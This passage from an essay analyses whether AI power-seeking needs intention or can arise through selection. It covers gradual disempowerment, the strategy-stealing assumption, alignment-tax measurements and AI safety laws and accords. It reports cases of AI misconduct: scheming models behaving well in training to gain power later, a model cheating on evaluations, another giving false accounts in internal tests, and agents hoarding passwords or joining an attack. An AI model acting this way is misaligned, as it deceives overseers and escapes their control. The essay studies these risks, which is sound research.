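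Critch also describes a "flash war", in which two countries build systems that detect an attack and retaliate automatically, and a malfunction in one starts a war that kills everyone. The story involves no AI that wants power, and no variants that last longer or copy themselves more than others. An argument can therefore work without an agent that wants power and still not rely on selection.

A separate question is whether the production web could form if every company's AI did what its owners wanted. Hendrycks's evolutionary argument belongs in the same category as the slow production web, because he also expects AI systems to gain control through competition, whether or not they want it.

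### When nobody needs people

In the production web, people lose their influence long before they run out of oxygen. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) explain how people could lose influence in the economy, in culture and in the state. They think these systems serve people fairly well at present because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because the systems need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers and so cannot neglect them for long. This dependence is easy to overlook because every economy and state so far has had it.

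In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of it for more than a century. People earn money by being useful, and their spending determines much of what companies produce. If AI systems can do the same work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge lose business to companies that don't. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because students and employers stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over.

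Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and pays 60 of them in wages. Output then grows tenfold while the share of wages falls to 6 per cent, so workers still receive 60 units. If prices haven't changed, they can buy as many factory goods as before, but they now direct a much smaller share of production. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If the price of land has risen tenfold along with output, the same wages buy only a tenth as much land. When people can no longer afford enough land, energy or food, their disempowerment is absolute.

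Culture has depended on people to carry it, so a belief that ruined a community tended to disappear with that community, which limited how harmful beliefs could become. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could keep such a belief going without any people holding it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example that did little harm. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile and hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts became training material for later models. Models from other companies will now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting, and this didn't require anyone to want the character to last.

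States need taxes, and they need soldiers and police who will obey. Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, see this dependence as one reason rulers extended education and political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also had automated police, it would no longer have to worry that officers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

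These systems may not correct one another. If wages fall, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but this would turn an economic problem into a political one, because people would depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. Companies can also use their profits to influence the rules, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument that humans could lose influence doesn't need an AI that wants power, since they describe the loss as possible "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. Human goals still explain much of it. Managers want profits, ministers want security and lonely people want company, while selection removes the managers and governments that resist adopting AI. Only a few of the extreme outcomes require an AI that wants power, such as one in which AI systems manipulate people into serving the systems' own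 goals. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the result of many agents.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection to the diagnosis. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and that they show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He makes the same complaint about Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms slowly weaken society until a shock brings it down. Jedlička points out that people respond to what they believe is coming, just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail. Fear of advanced AI might therefore disrupt society before the AI arrives, which he calls a social singularity.

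The charge is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation, and argue that these lose their force once machines can replace the strikers. Jedlička's best point is about timing: people who see the loss coming can strike while employers still need them. But expecting the loss also leads students to abandon the skills that would make a strike effective. His critique makes gradual disempowerment less certain, but it doesn't show that resistance would usually succeed.

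### What selection cannot reward

In the arguments that still hold without an agent that wants power, any power that AI systems gain comes from a long series of small changes. These arguments don't describe AI systems waiting for a chance and then suddenly seizing power, because selection favours what has already worked, whereas an agent with a goal can act on what it expects to work.

Carlsmith observes that most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. They would do it because they can foresee what the money would buy, not because their ancestors survived by collecting such cheques. Suppose that half of all AI systems have a built-in rule to seize control of the country if a certain opportunity arises, and that it has never arisen. The two halves have behaved alike and left equally many successors. The covariance between the rule and fitness in the Price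 equation is therefore zero, and selection does nothing to spread the rule. If the rule lowers a system's rate of copying by 0.1 per cent a round, the ratio of systems with the rule to systems without it falls to 37 per cent of its starting value after 1,000 rounds and to less than 1 per cent after 5,000.

Selection also cannot spread the habit of taking over once a system has taken control of everything, because that system has no rivals left to outcompete.

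Removing AI systems that try to seize power too early raises the share of patient systems among those left, but it doesn't favour them over harmless ones. Suppose that, of 100 systems, 30 would try to seize power at the first small opportunity, 20 would wait for a large one, and 50 would never try. If people catch and remove the 30 hasty systems, the share of patient systems rises from 20 to 29 per cent and the share of harmless systems rises from 50 to 71 per cent. There are still five harmless systems for every two patient ones. Nor does the removal explain where the patient systems came from.

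A defender of the selectional view could reply that a disposition selected in small cases may carry over to a large one. For example, thousands of agents might do better by taking any unguarded resource, and one of them might later find an unguarded power grid. Carlsmith sketches a similar argument without referring to goals. If a system has brought about a certain result in many complicated situations, and we expect its behaviour to extend to a new one where power would help, we should expect it to seek power there. He notes that this argument depends heavily on the expectation that the behaviour will extend. The argument is also weaker if developers selected the system for getting results without visible power-seeking.

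Experiments support part of the reply. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek, rewarding one for staying out of sight and the other for seeing its opponents. Both learned to control boxes and ramps, although nobody rewarded them for that. The seekers used a ramp to get into the hiders' room, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first. Selection can therefore produce a habit of seizing resources. But the players learned each tactic over many games in which it increased their reward, and no game required them to prepare for something that had never happened.

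Other cases raise doubts about whether such habits would lead to power in new situations. David Ackley and Michael Littman evolved simulated creatures that could hide from predators in trees. The creatures became so attached to trees that, once past reproductive age, they would starve rather than leave them. A system trained on mazes where a green arrow always marked the exit may follow the arrow in a new maze where it points elsewhere. In both cases the disposition carries over, but it stays tied to the old cue rather than to the result that made the cue useful. An agent with a habit of taking unguarded passwords might likewise keep collecting useless ones instead of taking control of an unprotected power grid.

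A large takeover would also involve steps that have no small counterpart, such as dealing with an army. Suppose it takes ten steps, and old habits happen to produce the right action at each with a probability of 80 per cent. The chance of getting all ten right is then about 11 per cent (0.8^10). Many copies could try, but people would probably notice the failures and prepare for the next attempt. At 99 per cent a step, the chance rises to 90 per cent, but a system that chose correctly that often through a series of unfamiliar obstacles would pass the tests for having a goal. The reply therefore works best in cases that restore the deleted premise that the system has a goal.

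Small dispositions can do great harm without a plan. If 100,000 agents each keep the passwords they come across, together they may hold access to much of a country's infrastructure, though none of them has tried to take it over. An accident or an attacker could then cause enormous damage. Selection can explain this gradual build-up of power.

### What takes the place of the wish for power

Carlsmith's argument relies on an agent's persistence, whereas the production web and gradual disempowerment arguments assume that competition will continue and that it will reward handing control to machines. Kulveit and colleagues quote MacInnes and others, who write that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." This applies to handing over control only if doing so is effective. If customers pay more for services that people supervise, or if automated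 companies make expensive mistakes, competition will favour human control. Competition might also end, for example if a single government came to own all the large AI companies. People could still lose their influence in that case, but somebody's decisions would explain the loss better than selection would.

Selection also requires that whatever succeeds persists. A company that gains from automating its purchasing has to keep the system, and other companies have to copy it accurately enough to get the same advantage. Software makes this easy. But if companies replaced their management software every year with an unrelated design, changes in its behaviour would not accumulate in any direction.

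The most doubtful premise is that people keep their influence only as long as somebody needs them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies try hard not to offend them. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is. These cases show that laws and voting rights can protect people whose labour a state could do without. But they offer limited reassurance, because pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and Norway still depends on Norwegians to staff its army and collect its taxes. No country has yet tried to keep its citizens in charge when it needed hardly any of them.

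Keeping their shares in the automated companies might also protect people. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's point that the English landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite starting from a strong position. The aristocrats kept much of their wealth for a long time, so the example suggests a loss of influence more than of livelihood.

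These premises also offer an answer to Carlsmith's objection that people can contain a system that doesn't seek power. Carlsmith acknowledges that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than a nuclear leak is, because they spread and are hard to remove even though they don't plan. Selection could make AI systems similarly hard to remove, as in Hendrycks's example of the office that depends on its system for wages. But people eradicated smallpox, partly because the virus could not foresee vaccination and prepare for it. The objection therefore still largely holds as long as people can agree to act and can do without whatever they switch off, but a system they can't do without can stay in place without resisting them.

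| Argument | Role of intention | Role of selection | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith on power-seeking AI | Essential: AI systems seek power as a means | Competition encourages people to deploy flawed systems | Capable planners with flawed goals keep passing up easy chances to gain power, even in unfamiliar situations |
| Carlsmith on scheming | Essential: the model behaves well to gain power later | Training may favour schemers or work against them | Models with long-term goals don't behave better in training to protect their future influence |
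| Christiano, Part I | People choose the measures, and no AI need want power | Trial and error keeps whatever improves the measure | People replace bad measures faster than AI systems learn to exploit them |
| Christiano, Part II | Essential at the end, when influence-seekers turn on people | Puts influence-seekers in positions of trust | Good behaviour in tests still predicts behaviour after systems gain real authority |
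| Critch on the slow production web | Companies want profit, and no AI need want power | Automated companies outlast the others | Companies that keep people in charge hold their market share against fully automated rivals |
| Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment | People and institutions follow their own interests | Those who refuse to replace people lose ground | Citizens keep their influence over laws and budgets as the share of income from work falls |

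## What does aligning individual agents fix, and what does it leave?

An aligned agent tries to do what the people it serves want. If an AI system gathers power because power would help it reach some other goal, aligning it removes the cause, and Carlsmith's two arguments lose their main premise. An agent that tried to do what OpenAI wanted would not have joined the attack on Hugging Face, whatever it believed about the scorer. Almost all the attackers were copies of one model, so changing that model's goals would have changed the goals of almost all the attackers at once.

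An aligned agent may still gather power for somebody else. If a bakery owner wants better bread, her agent might buy the mill, but it would sell it if she asked. So how much power the agent gathers depends on what she wants.

### A small disadvantage, repeated

Alignment can also become rarer without any agent changing its goals. Suppose that 90 of every 100 AI agents in use are aligned. In each round, an aligned agent leaves 5 per cent fewer copies than an unaligned one, perhaps because it stops to ask permission and finishes less work. Every copy has the same goals as its original. There are nine aligned agents for every unaligned one at the start, and each round multiplies that ratio by 0.95. After 50 rounds it is

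9 × 0.95^50 = 0.69,

so aligned agents make up about 41 per cent of the population. They lose their majority in the forty-third round. In the Price equation, the whole decline comes from the covariance between alignment and number of copies.

| Copies an aligned agent leaves, compared with an unaligned one | Aligned share after 50 rounds | Aligned share after 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% fewer | 41% | 0.03% |
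| 1% fewer | 84% | 55% |
| The same number | 90% | 90% |
| 1% more | 94% | 98.5% |

Aligning more agents at the start helps less than one might expect. If 99 per cent are aligned and the disadvantage is still 5 per cent, they lose their majority in the ninetieth round, so cutting the number of unaligned agents by a factor of ten delays the loss by 47 rounds. If all the agents are aligned, no unaligned agent can spread until somebody builds one or a training run produces one by mistake.

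For deployed AI systems, a copy could be a new subscription, a helper that an agent starts, or a later model that a company bases on an earlier one. The length of a round depends on which of these counts as a copy. Fifty quarterly releases take twelve and a half years, fifty monthly renewals take about four, and an agent that starts helpers might get through fifty rounds in an afternoon. A cautious agent could lose hardly any customers in a month and still start far fewer helpers than a bold one. There are few large AI developers, so real shares would move in jumps, and one company's decision to drop a model could outweigh many rounds of small differences.

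### Can aligned agents use the same strategies?

This example assumes the disadvantage, and Christiano gave a reason to doubt it in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much influence, which they could then use for whatever they turned out to want. The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any move and then use that strategy herself.

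An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that works for a charity would both earn money, buy computers and protect their accounts. They would differ only in what they eventually did with what they gained. The patient system, likewise, put off protecting its rainforests until it had no rivals. If the assumption holds, aligned systems that start with 90 per cent of the resources should keep about that share.

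Alignment also offers an answer to the worry that people will lose their influence once nobody needs their work. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and what those values are about. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the parents provide the values, the guard provides the labour, and the children are what the parents care about. People might similarly direct AI systems that do all the work. Carlsmith expects human labour to become hopelessly uncompetitive in the long run, but he does not infer that human values must become uncompetitive too.

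Christiano listed exceptions, and *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on his post, groups them by type. Some goals make influence easier to gather. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions for a goal that people can check, such as profit, than for one they can't, and simple goals are easier to coordinate around. Some values need living people to decide what resources are eventually used for, so their supporters have to protect those people too. Some values may also be easier to persuade people to adopt. Finally, the argument from symmetry works for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, but real conflicts aren't like that, so one side can win concessions by threatening to destroy things the other cares about.

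Another exception is that people may care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does. Christiano thought this would give the AI only a one-time advantage, which would change the agents' shares much less than a continuing one. If the aligned agents in the table lost 5 per cent once and then copied as fast as the rest, their share would fall from 90 to 89.5 per cent and stay there. In the discussion of the post, Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's potential value.

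Wei Dai's main objection was that people make mistakes, so an AI that respects its user's mistaken wishes will compete less well than one that plans freely for a goal. Christiano replied that he had in mind a broad request to make money and leave the user in control of it, rather than an instruction like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". Wei Dai suspected him of using a narrow idea of the user's wishes to show that the AI was safe and a wide one to show that it was competitive. Christiano answered that by the user's wishes he meant what the user would want on reflection. That removes the inconsistency, but the AI then has to work out what that is, which an unaligned rival doesn't have to do.

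Carlsmith adds that good values themselves put an agent at a disadvantage, even if aligning it took no effort. An agent that refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies available. His extreme case is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume and might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. Neither a charity nor a paperclip maker would copy that strategy, because it would destroy the resources they wanted from the galaxy. Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, though he says the outcome in the locust case depends on the physics of space travel.

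In a later exchange with Critch, Christiano estimated how quickly such a disadvantage would matter. He thought someone who saved 95 per cent when the average was 99 per cent would lose about half his share by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, the loss is only about 31 per cent. The decline to 41 per cent looks much faster, but fifty rounds can involve far more growth. If unaligned agents doubled in number every round, they would multiply by about 10^15. Christiano's estimate is therefore reassuring about shares that change through growth, but less so about shares that change because customers replace one agent with another, which can happen without the market growing.

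### Where would the profits go?

Critch's production web seems to be a case in which companies' AI systems serve their owners and people still die out. In the online discussion, Christiano asked at what point a firm run by aligned AIs would use its resources against its shareholders. Such a firm would automate as fast as any other and take part in the same trades. Competition explains why it produces and invests so much, but not what happens to the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, the firm's AIs would work as hard to secure them for the shareholders as they would to secure electricity for the factories. If the automated chief executive saw disaster coming, it would tell the board.

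Critch replied that by then the board would have told the executive not to wait for it. In his scenario, the two at first meet regularly to check that the executive's decisions are what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer. The executive warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board does the same and wishes the others would stop. Critch called this a failure of bargaining between boards. He also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

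Christiano considers an executive that keeps its board content while moving further from what the board really wants a clear case of misalignment. Critch had asked how anyone could infer misalignment in his story, other than from its bad ending. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) argues more generally that if every harmful outcome counts as evidence of misalignment, then misalignment can explain any failure and no test can refute the explanation. Großmann would judge a system against a target that somebody fixed beforehand, much as courts judge negligence by what a person could have known at the time. Christiano's standard meets this requirement because he asks whether the system would return the resources on request, which the board could find out before anything went wrong.

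Christiano's argument about the ending is the stronger one. If the executives warn their boards and hand back resources when asked, the shareholders don't die of thirst unless they, or somebody with power over them, choose to continue. Shulman thought governments would step in, because they already regulate companies for much less serious reasons and would have AI advisers that told them the truth about the danger. He argued that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, which makes a bargain feasible. Critch was less confident. He put the chance that two or more cultures would race each other into human extinction this century at 10 per cent or more, and the chance of a single system taking over the world at about 3 per cent or less. These are personal estimates, and he said both were well below his figures of three years earlier.

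Critch also argued that the parts of rival societies devoted to production would cooperate with each other better than the societies themselves did. Christiano asked for an example and objected that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that sold them, so he saw no reason for selection to favour giving them away. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if it benefited both. That is possible, but it is an ordinary bargain, and it doesn't explain why producers would bargain better than governments.

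His account of the boards is stronger. Each board can give up control one reasonable decision at a time, even with an honest adviser, because it would otherwise fall behind. Christiano's question also covers only shareholders' interests, and a company could serve those faithfully while ruining the farmland of people who own no shares.

### What does alignment cost?

Whether aligned agents lose ground depends on how large their disadvantage is, and whether they have one at all. Researchers have mostly looked for it in test scores. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax on a reasoning model as

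tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it,

and sets it at zero if the score does not fall. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" bring. The first definition is better, because it leaves the question to the evidence.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) reports scores for two small open models at different strengths of alignment. The scores below are for strengths 0 and 2.

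| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, from 0 to 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B, from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 59.8 to 60.0 | 71.4 to 69.3 |
| General knowledge in Chinese (CMMLU) | 47.6 to 48.0 | 81.8 to 80.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 57.0 to 54.7 | 82.2 to 65.5 |
| Truthful answers (TruthfulQA) | 54.3 to 61.1 | 56.4 to 61.1 |

The paper describes the overall loss in reasoning as slight. That fits most of the results, but Qwen's mathematics score fell by a fifth. Both models became more truthful, which a buyer might well pay for.

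Other experiments also found that safety training weakened a model's abilities. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples, and the set that made it safer also did more damage to its general abilities. Methods for reducing the damage still left a small loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several of these methods. One freezes the parts of the network that matter most for reasoning while safety training changes the rest. Another uses safety examples with shorter reasoning, which gave a better trade-off between safety and ability. The paper also cites work in which training a model to reason made it much less safe. In that case, later versions of an aligned model are less aligned, a possibility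 the 90 per cent example excluded by assuming perfect copies.

The alignment tax varies by method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic documents to the text a model is first trained on, and reports what appears to be a marginal effect on general abilities. It also counts the difficulty of using a technique as part of the tax, and its method needs no new algorithm. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that studies of the tax measure different things and together give no reason to assume an unavoidable loss of usefulness. That seems a fair reading, because some methods make a model noticeably worse at reasoning while others hardly affect it. The size of the tax may therefore depend more on the developer's choice of method than on any general law.

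None of these studies measures sales, so they don't show how much a five-point drop on a test would change the number of copies. A model that is one point behind may lose most buyers if they want the highest score on a ranking, but buyers who want an assistant that can do the accounts may not notice a difference of ten points. Critch thought reliability mattered to deployment mainly as a threshold. On that view, a company makes its system reliable enough to serve whoever pays for it, and earns little by improving it further.

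Whether alignment helps or hurts a model in the market also depends on what buyers can see. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated time horizon was far longer when METR counted its cheating as success. To a customer who couldn't detect the cheating, the model would seem that much more capable and an honest competitor would look weak by comparison, but a customer who checked the work might prefer the honest one. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that caution also has a commercial cost, since it left the company with less to sell, at least for a time.

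### Loyal to whom?

"Alignment" can mean that an agent is loyal to its buyer or that it is good for everybody, and buyers have much more reason to pay for the first. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) gives the example of AI agents that organise disaster relief. The agents share the goal of delivering aid effectively, but each national government wants its own citizens to come first. When the agents negotiate over airspace and supply routes, one that serves its government faithfully may delay food for people who need it more.

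Loyal agents can also leave all their users worse off. Suppose five bakeries share a market worth £100,000 a year in profit before advertising costs, and each has an agent that decides whether to spend £10,000 on advertising. A bakery that advertises attracts four times as many customers as one that doesn't. If none of them advertises, each owner makes £20,000. If only one does, it wins half the market and makes £40,000 after paying for the advertising. The other agents respond by advertising too, and once all five do, each bakery is back to a fifth of the market and makes £10,000. An agent that then stopped would cut its owner's profit to about £5,900. The owners therefore end up with half the profit they would have made if none had advertised, even though each agent did the best it could for its owner given what the others did.

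Großmann says that alignment does not compose, so aligned individuals can form a harmful collective. He cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organisations of several AI agents could become more effective at reaching their goals while becoming less aligned. But the bakers' agents might also help to end the contest. A loyal agent would tell its owner that all five bakers would gain from a truce, and it might be better than she is at arranging one. People sometimes manage to coordinate, and Christiano expected reasonably aligned AI systems to coordinate much as people do.

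Carlsmith is optimistic about contests of this kind because everybody in them would prefer to stop. He distinguishes them from the contest with the locusts, who would turn down any truce because they want only to grow and consume. The bakers' problem is that no owner can safely stop first. Even if they all agreed to stop, the truce would serve the five owners, who might next agree to raise the price of bread.

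One could instead build agents that weigh the interests of everyone they affect. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that aligning such a system means deciding how to combine people's conflicting preferences, which the usual method of training on human feedback largely doesn't address. It derives ways to maximise total welfare while limiting the harm to any person or group. It tests them on people's preferences about allocating kidneys and distributing donated food, which are decisions that a single authority could make for everyone.

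In the bakery town, each owner chooses her own agent. Suppose one of them buys an agent that cares about all five bakeries and therefore refuses to advertise. This saves the town £10,000 in advertising, but its owner makes about £5,900 while the other four make about £13,500 each. When she next chooses an agent, she has a good reason to pick one that is loyal to her.

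## How can the conditions of selection be changed?

The baker whose agent cares about all five bakeries loses money because her rivals' agents keep advertising. The town council could change this without altering any of the agents. Suppose it charges £25,000 for a licence to advertise. A bakery that advertised alone would still win half the market, but after paying for the advertising and the licence it would make £15,000, less than the £20,000 it makes if nobody advertises. Advertising is also the worse choice if some or all of the other bakeries advertise. Each loyal agent will therefore advise its owner not to advertise, and each owner will make £20,000.

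The council has changed the selection environment, and people could do the same for AI systems. They can influence which variants arise, which can be copied, what makes a variant succeed, and how hard and how often they compete.

### Which variants arise

Several of Hendrycks's proposals would change an AI system before it has any rivals. One is to train it on better objectives. Because a system that pursues a single value may override other values, he suggests that it simulate a "moral parliament". If people think there is a 40 per cent chance that utilitarianism is right, and a 30 per cent chance each for Kantian ethics and virtue ethics, delegates for the three theories hold seats in those proportions. They bargain and vote, and the system does what they decide. In his example, the utilitarian delegates want to replace humanity with happier machines, but the Kantian delegates forbid it.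 They agree to keep people alive and make them as happy as possible. This outcome depends on at least one powerful group of delegates objecting to the replacement.

Hendrycks also proposes safeguards inside the system. One is an artificial conscience, a separate module that would examine the actions an agent is considering and remove the harmful ones. Other tools would inspect the network for deception. He warns that even a perfect test of honesty could fail, because selection could favor systems that deceive themselves. The biologist Robert Trivers argued that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. Similarly, an AI system that sincerely believed a dangerous plan to be safe would pass the test.

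A developer can take these steps only with its own models. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, analysts expect about 30 models to exceed 10²⁶ training operations by 2027, and over 200 by 2030. If each model independently had a 1 per cent chance of acquiring some dangerous disposition, the chance that at least one would acquire it would be 26 per cent with 30 models and 87 per cent with 200. Real models share data and methods, so their chances are not independent, but better training at one company still doesn't change other companies' models. If the disposition helps a model to spread, one model with it may be enough for the disposition to become common.

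### What gets copied

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry therefore propose, as the main safeguard, keeping the reproduction of AI systems under centralised human control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says this control must be "absolute and complete". Such control would keep AI development under breeder selection rather than ecosystem selection.

To enforce such a rule, a regulator has to know which systems are close to escaping it. Most risk assessments ask what a model can do. Rana and Singh would add an "evolvability risk assessment", which asks whether the system around the model could become a lineage. It covers five properties:

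- whether the system can start new copies of itself;
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to later versions;
- whether anything can alter them, for example by rewriting or merging;
- whether rewards, benchmarks, sales or the avoidance of controls favour some versions;
- whether the system can reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's internal processes.

Persistence, alteration and unequal success are close to Lewontin's conditions for selection. Rana and Singh's example is Continual Harness, an agent that improves its own prompt, skills and memory during one uninterrupted run. A single agent's changes occur within one lineage, but selection could begin once somebody copied the improved versions and dropped the others.

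Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, merged models and reward models. An agent could be released only if it could not acquire cloud computers or deploy itself without supervision, and if every variant carried a signature that its developer could revoke. These rules are clear, but they are mostly prohibitions rather than the measurable thresholds that Rana and Singh ask for. They don't specify how much persistence or variation is too much. Revocation also works only if the computers that run a model are set up to reject it once its signature is revoked. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model to their own machine can ignore the signature.

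Boudry doubts that the danger is close, but in Quillette he agrees with Müller and colleagues that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on the threshold of human-level intelligence. An assessment of evolvability would not depend on that threshold. Even a fairly simple system could fail the assessment, just as the rabies virus can manipulate a mammal without any intelligence.

### What makes a variant succeed

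Most laws try to change what is profitable and do not regulate copying. Suppose a bold agent earns £105 in the time a cautious one earns £100. If inspectors catch one bold agent in ten, the fine has to be at least £50 to cancel the advantage. If they catch one in a hundred, it has to be at least £500, nearly five times what the agent earned. Better detection can therefore reduce the advantage as much as a larger fine.

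Illinois has gone furthest among American states in requiring outside scrutiny of AI developers. On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, note that California and New York already had similar laws, but that Illinois added an annual independent audit. It did so even though the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws on AI developers.

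Illinois's law puts the heaviest duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*, each must publish a framework that defines its thresholds for catastrophic risk, describes its safeguards, and covers the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* reports that their auditors must have no financial conflicts and must have expertise in the safety of such models, and that the companies must publish a summary of the auditors' findings and a redacted report. The ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk begins on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.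 The audits don't begin until 1 January 2028, so there is no evidence yet on whether they work.

The law covers any large developer whose models people in Illinois can use, so a company's main rivals carry the same burden. Leaving the market would be expensive. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market. OpenAI endorsed the bill and published a governance framework designed to match all three laws. This is how a change in the selection environment should work, because companies can adapt to the rule without losing ground to rivals that ignore it.

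But the developer writes the thresholds, and the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law and its own framework. Aviation regulation, which Hendrycks takes as a model, is stricter. The American regulator approves a new aircraft before it enters service, whereas a developer in Illinois has to publish a report before or when it releases an AI model.

The definition of catastrophic risk in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* is also narrow, referring to death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". People could lose nearly all their influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe without any such incident. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to evade control in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, but only if this happens outside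 a controlled test. This rule would probably not have required OpenAI to report the false accounts that GPT-6.1 Astra gave in internal tests.

Other governments are considering similar rules. DLA Piper (2026) describes a bipartisan draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license the organisations that audit large developers. Virginia has told its officials to study the idea.

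At the federal level, companies have so far made a voluntary promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control: monitoring of models in training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord isn't a law and names no common auditor or testing method. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the text allows that its measures might later become law.

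The signatories have since agreed, at a meeting on 3 December, to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date. These deadlines are quicker than those in Illinois. But a company that misses them faces no legal penalty, so the accord changes what succeeds only if customers, investors or the other signatories react.

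Neither measure stops competition from rewarding companies that replace people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting the assets that AI systems may own, and taxing revenue from AI to subsidise human participation. They acknowledge that these rules give up some of the value AI could produce, and that the incentive to evade them grows with the value given up. Suppose a loaf costs £1 to make in a bakery run by people and 80p in an automated one. A tax of 20p removes the automated bakery's advantage. If automation later cuts the cost to 20p, the tax has to rise to 80p, and the owner saves four times as much on each loaf she doesn't declare. The rules also work poorly unless most countries adopt them, because otherwise the strongest economies might be those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect these limits to serve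 mostly as stopgaps.

Kulveit and colleagues put more hope in making people effective participants. AI delegates could represent citizens' interests at the speed of automated negotiations, and democratic procedures could become faster and more representative. Governments could also measure the loss of influence, for instance by tracking AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and the amount these systems spend without supervision. But Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody yet has a compelling picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence, and they call for research into "ecosystem alignment".

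### How hard and how often variants compete

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. It dropped its pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's leaders made this change deliberately, but the new condition shows how much a company's restraint can depend on its rivals.

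A promise to pause only when clearly ahead gives the least protection in the closest races. If two developers have each made this promise and are level, neither pauses, however dangerous their models may be. If one gains a six-month lead, it can pause for about six months before its rival catches up. But a company that keeps an unconditional promise to pause may fall behind, and its caution will then apply to a smaller share of the models in use. A company can still hold back alone, at least for a time, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

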